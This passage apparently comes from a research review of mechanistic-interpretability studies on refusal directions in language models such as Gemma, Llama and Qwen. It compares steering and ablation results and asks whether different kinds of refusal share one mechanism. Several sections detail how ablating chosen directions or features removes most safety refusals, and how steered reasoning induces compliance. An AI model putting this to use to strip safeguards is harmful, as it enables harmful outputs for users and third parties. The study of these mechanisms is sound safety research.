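Seven of the directions concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, impossible to answer definitively, beyond the model's abilities, or "humanizing". Each direction comes from a comparison between 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt had an average cosine above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds.

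However, the cosines can't show how much the 11 kinds of refusal have in common, because ten of the directions take their benign prompts from the same pool. The shared average enters these directions with the same sign, so if the averages are perpendicular and equally long, two unrelated kinds of refusal have a cosine of 0.5, which is in the middle of the typical range. A shared average also distorted the cosine between the response directions of Chua and colleagues, but it entered those with opposite signs, which gives −0.5 under the same assumptions.

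Joad and colleagues compared the effects of steering on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, half of which the unsteered model refused. At the strengths in the main results, no direction increased refusals of harmful prompts without also increasing refusals of benign ones. With every direction, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of benign ones. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly with most directions, but with the one for incomplete requests it refused only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones. Joad and colleagues concluded that the directions act as a single control that turns refusal up or down.

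### Ablation gives a different answer

In another experiment, Joad and colleagues ablated one direction at a time and measured how many refusals disappeared. The table gives the percentage for each model on test prompts from all 11 categories.

| Ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing requests | 1.3 | 0.4 | 19.5 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
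| Indeterminate requests | 2.6 | 1.3 | 22.3 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 0.4 | 19.1 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 14.1 | 39.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| Professional advice | 8.2 | 0.0 | 19.5 |
| Safety, WildGuard dataset | 12.5 | 1.8 | 14.1 |
| Safety, CoCoNot dataset | 59.5 | 0.4 | 32.0 |
| Unsafe against similar-sounding safe requests | 91.8 | 1.3 | 39.8 |
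| Equal mixture of all 11 kinds, mean of 5 runs | 35.0 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Mixture of short, plainly refused questions, mean of 5 runs | 51.4 | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| Selected WildGuard prompts | 87.1 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

Most directions for a single category removed few refusals, while the best broader directions removed 87.1% in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma and 69.5% in Llama. The paper's summary attributes these figures to the equal mixture, but in its appendix the Qwen figure matches the row for the selected WildGuard prompts, and the other two match the best single run with short questions. Mixing categories isn't always necessary, since a direction for one category removed 91.8% in Qwen.

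The Llama column probably overstates the effect of the weaker directions. It covers 256 prompts that a small Qwen model refused, but Llama apparently refused only 203 of them. The other 53, about 21%, could then count as removed refusals without any intervention, and seven of the 11 directions score below 21%.

In the table, ablating the WildGuard safety direction removes almost no refusals in Gemma. This seems to contradict the paper's text, which states that ablating a safety direction suppresses most refusals. In the experiment behind that statement, Gemma refused only 0% to 15% of prompts in the seven safety-related categories after the ablation, and 34% to 45% in the other four.

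The most likely explanation is that these are different vectors. Joad and colleagues don't specify which safety direction they ablated, but its effects resemble those of the direction from selected WildGuard prompts, which removed 95.7% of Gemma's safety-related refusals and 25% of the others. The effects match only roughly for the other categories, where the test prompts also differed. If this explanation is right, one well-chosen direction suppresses safety refusals broadly, while most of the category directions don't.

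The failures don't prove that there are separate mechanisms. Two directions built from the same WildGuard dataset removed 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals, although both compare harmful prompts with benign ones. The choice of prompts must therefore matter a great deal, not only the kind of refusal. Several category directions also seem to fail within their own category. The hate-speech direction removed one of 163 refusals on safety-related prompts in Gemma, so poor transfer to other categories is not the main problem.

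### Shared features and different wording

Joad and colleagues use features from a sparse autoencoder to explain why steering along different refusal directions has a common effect. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. Many features appeared in all 11 lists. They describe these as a shared core, supplemented by features for particular styles and topics. Each direction would then be a different combination of the shared core and some specialised features.

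The size of this core is uncertain, because the paper reports both 517 and 893 features for the same layer. Sharing benign prompts across categories could also inflate it, because a feature that is rarely active on those prompts has an advantage in the list for nearly every kind of refusal. Separate benign prompts for each category would remove this source of false dependence.

The specialised features are supposed to explain why steered models refuse in different ways. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it is an AI and can't act in the real world. A model steered along the WildGuard direction said that stealing is illegal and immoral. Joad and colleagues classified the reasons given in 25 steered responses per direction. In Gemma, the humanizing and unsupported directions produced only refusals that cited the model's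 limitations, and three of the seven safety-related directions produced only safety refusals.

The styles were less distinct in other models. In Llama, the most common reason for refusal under the humanizing direction was safety, at 48%. In Qwen, 60% of responses under the incomplete-request direction weren't refusals, although the model had refused the same prompts without steering. This reduction doesn't fit the idea that refusal has a single control.

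The style of a refusal might reflect the topics of the prompts used to build the direction. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping their topics. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing such limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six rewrites shifted the model's stated reasons as intended, though three of these shifted only 4 to 7 responses. The other two had no clear effect.

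Khindkar and Povarova changed the wording of a model's refusals with little effect on whether it refused. They added a direction for harmful content while Gemma-2-9B processed ten prompts about its own instructions, which it already declined to reveal. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 words or word pieces, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 with random directions, and the model still refused more than 80% of the time. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. The change in wording may be more than stylistic, because if the direction makes the model represent the question as harmful, a refusal that mentions harm gives a different reason for refusing.

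The scoring also makes the directions look more alike. Joad and colleagues' automatic classifier agreed well with people on clear cases, but it could label a request for clarification as a refusal. In one example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. Because the score counts different kinds of response as refusals, a direction that makes the model ask questions and another that makes it cite the law can have the same measured effect.

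### What happens at weaker strengths

Near-total refusal is poor evidence of a shared mechanism because different mechanisms can all raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a benign prompt are −2, a rate of 12%. Adding one direction raises the log-odds by 6, and adding another raises them by 10 through a different mechanism. The refusal rates become 98.2% and almost 100%, so the directions look nearly identical even though the second has a much larger effect on the log-odds.

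Joad and colleagues also report weaker steering. The table averages their Gemma results over the seven safety-related directions and the four others.

| Strength | Safety-related: harmful / benign prompts refused | Others: harmful / benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% / 24% | 93% / 22% |
| 30 | 98% / 65% | 94% / 39% |
| 60 | 100% / 99% | 97% / 63% |
| 100 | 100% / 100% | 99% / 93% |

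The two groups clearly differ at strengths of 30 and 60, but the safety-related directions at 30 give almost the same pair of rates as the others at 60. This fits a shared trade-off in which the other directions need about twice the strength. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strength and converge at high strength, where they give the near-identical results seen in the main experiment.

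This comparison has two problems. Refusal of harmful prompts already averages above 90% at the weakest steering strength, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The paper also gives both rates as 50% without steering, which would mean that weak steering towards refusal halved unwarranted refusals. The unsteered rates for this experiment were probably different, so the table can't show how much the weakest steering changed them.

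In a separate experiment, Joad and colleagues avoided the ceiling by starting from refusal rates of 50%. They steered Gemma with directions built from autoencoder features. At an intermediate strength, the safety-related directions raised warranted refusals by an average of 30 percentage points and unwarranted ones by 11, while the other directions raised them by 18 and 7. The ratio of warranted to unwarranted increases is about 2.5 in both groups, which again suggests that the directions share one trade-off but differ in potency.

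Llama fits this pattern less well. Without steering, it refused 44% of harmful and 26% of benign prompts. At the strongest setting in the weaker range, the safety-related directions and the other directions both raised unwarranted refusals by about 5 percentage points, but the safety-related ones raised warranted refusals by 14 points and the others by 6.5. If the two groups differed only in potency, an equal rise in unwarranted refusals should come with an equal rise in warranted ones. The difference suggests that safety-related directions add refusals more selectively, but it needs confirmation because each direction was tested on only 100 prompts of each kind.

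The results at the weaker strengths therefore support a common trade-off better in Gemma than in Llama. Even a perfect match between the trade-offs wouldn't show that the directions share a whole mechanism. Separate signals that add up to one refusal score would also produce that match, because prompts close to the refusal threshold would cross it first whichever signal increased.

### Steering dimensionality

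Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a researcher needs in order to control refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. Let $S(k)$ be the share of responses that remain coherent and change as intended when the intervention uses $k$ dimensions. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if

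$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t$$

Control should improve up to $t$ dimensions and then level off, whether steering induces the behaviour or ablation suppresses it. Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted the directions from 200 pairs of activations in three ways: clustering the differences (one cluster gives the ordinary mean difference), singular value decomposition, and principal component analysis.

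In both models, one dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests. All three methods found an effective direction in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama. This method subtracts the mean difference before measuring variation, so it can discard the direction that the simplest method finds.

Wang and colleagues also studied "refusal in general contexts", in which the model is instructed to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fusion. They built directions for this kind of refusal by comparing refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Even with five dimensions, they didn't get reliable control. Ablation had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusals but also made many responses incoherent.

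This result doesn't establish that general refusal has more than five dimensions, because the extraction method must have missed an effective direction. In Llama, the five-dimensional subspace also failed to suppress ordinary refusals of harmful requests, though a single direction from the other experiment could suppress them. The method used activations from the end of finished responses, which may represent the words of a refusal better than its cause.

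Ablating the safety directions suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when an instruction also told the model to refuse harmful requests, but had little effect when the instruction was to refuse everything. This suggests that such an instruction can cause refusal without the safety directions. Another possible explanation is that the instruction pushes refusal so far above its threshold that a partial reduction leaves the refusal rate unchanged.

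### Why many directions can share one control

One-dimensional control means that one direction is enough, and many different directions may meet that condition. Refusal cones could arise in this way: if refusal depends only on the activation's component along a unit vector $w$, adding any vector with a positive component along $w$ promotes it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general result. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. Two steering vectors have the same effect if

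$$Jv' = Jv, \quad\text{that is, if } v' = v + n \text{ with } Jn = 0$$

Whenever $J$ ignores some directions, infinitely many vectors $v'$ satisfy this, and they can point in quite different directions.

Ablation is much less forgiving. Take a vector $v$ of length one with cosine $c$ to $w$, and an activation that points along $w$. Steering along $v$ needs $1/c$ times the strength of steering along $w$, but ablating $v$ removes only $c^2$ of the refusal signal:

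| Cosine with $w$ | Strength needed | Signal removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 25% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 times | 9% |

If the model stops refusing once half the signal is gone, all three directions can induce refusal, but only ablating the closest one stops it. A single mechanism could therefore explain why the 11 directions have similar effects when added at high strength but different effects when ablated. This doesn't rule out multiple mechanisms, since real activations contain other components and the cosines between refusal directions didn't predict which ablations would work.

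A single direction can also control refusals that have separate causes. Suppose one detector writes to direction $u$ when a request is dangerous, another writes to a perpendicular direction $v$ when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and the model refuses when the components along $u$ and $v$ add up to more than 1. A dangerous request has the components $(2, 0)$, and a request about something unknown has $(0, 2)$. Ablating the direction halfway between $u$ and $v$ changes these to $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both sums are now 0, so ablating one direction stops both refusals even though the network has a separate detector for each.

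### Do the directions follow the same route?

Finding where the effects of two directions meet requires more than comparing outputs. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for the circuits, or sets of connections, through which steering changes refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?* They computed three steering vectors for the same layer, one as a difference in means and two through different kinds of training. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more.

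Cheng and colleagues then let each vector act only through another vector's circuit, and most of its effect remained. Randomly chosen circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10% of the effect. This is direct evidence that dissimilar vectors can act through the same later computation. But all three vectors were meant to control refusal of harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that different kinds of refusal use the same computation. A steering vector for an unrelated behaviour would be a useful control, since its circuit might also overlap with the refusal circuits.

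Two other studies compared different kinds of refusal more directly. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. They used pairs of prompts that shared a template, such as one asking who wrote a real novel and another asking who wrote an invented one. Steering with the direction for one kind of refusal also affected the others, while random vectors had no effect. They steered both toward and away from refusal, at several strengths, so their evidence of a shared effect doesn't depend only on cases where refusal reached its maximum.

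*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a knowledge refusal, a safety refusal and a separate answerable version of each, which avoids the problem of a shared benign average. In three models and their retrained versions, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues proposed that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers.

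They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction. This adds no evidence beyond the cosines, because they defined the common direction as the one halfway between the two. Either direction's projection onto it is therefore always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is their cosine, so even perpendicular directions would score 0.71. Classifiers trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63%. This asymmetry shows that the two kinds of refusal aren't interchangeable, although it concerns what can be read from activations, not what the model uses. Steering with either direction generally increased refusals of otherwise acceptable prompts, which supports some overlap, but the effects varied a lot between models.

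Khindkar and Povarova favour the view that separate circuits produce refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself. They ablated 250 autoencoder features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Removing the features for harmful content lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused 100% of questions about itself. Removing the other set lowered refusals of questions about the model to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

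This pattern resembles a double dissociation, although on questions about the model, the second ablation mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers, and a judge found little change in how far the model complied. Ablations would also have selective effects if two separate detectors fed one shared refusal stage. Removing the harmful-content features at layer 31 increased compliance on questions about the model, as one would expect if the two routes meet later in the network. The experiments used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, too few to settle whether the refusal mechanisms are separate or share a stage.

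### Three meanings of "mechanism"

Part of the disagreement between single-direction and multiple-direction accounts comes from counting different things:

| What counts as a mechanism | Evidence for several | Evidence for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Input: what leads the model to refuse | Harm, missing knowledge and ambiguity have different directions | The directions partly overlap |
| Route: the computation between that cause and the response | Some ablations affect one kind of refusal and spare another | Dissimilar vectors can work through the same circuit |
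| Output: what the model does | Models cite danger, inability or missing information | A classifier counts all of these as refusals |

Joad and colleagues report a single control for refusal, while Wollschläger and colleagues report several mechanisms. These findings are compatible if the control refers to the output and the mechanisms refer to inputs. For the reasons above, many directions can also be effective even if one dimension controls safety refusal. Whether different explanations for declining count as separate behaviours depends partly on what researchers choose to measure.

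Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating several representationally independent directions in Gemma 2-2B had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, but Wang and colleagues found little gain from further dimensions in two other models. The models may differ, but the methods did too. Wollschläger and colleagues trained each direction to affect refusal, whereas Wang and colleagues chose directions by how they summarised differences in activations. Adding a direction also can't improve control much if ablating the first has already removed nearly all refusals. Testing both sets of directions in the same models, on prompts where ablating one direction leaves an intermediate refusal rate, would show whether the results conflict.

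Reasoning models provide clearer evidence of a second route. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that they refuse through both their activations and their written reasoning. To isolate the influence of the text, the researchers took reasoning that a model had produced while steered towards compliance and gave it back to the model without steering. They also found that steering worked less well when the original reasoning stayed in place. The two routes are physically distinct because one passes through text, which a researcher can replace without changing the request or the steering vector.
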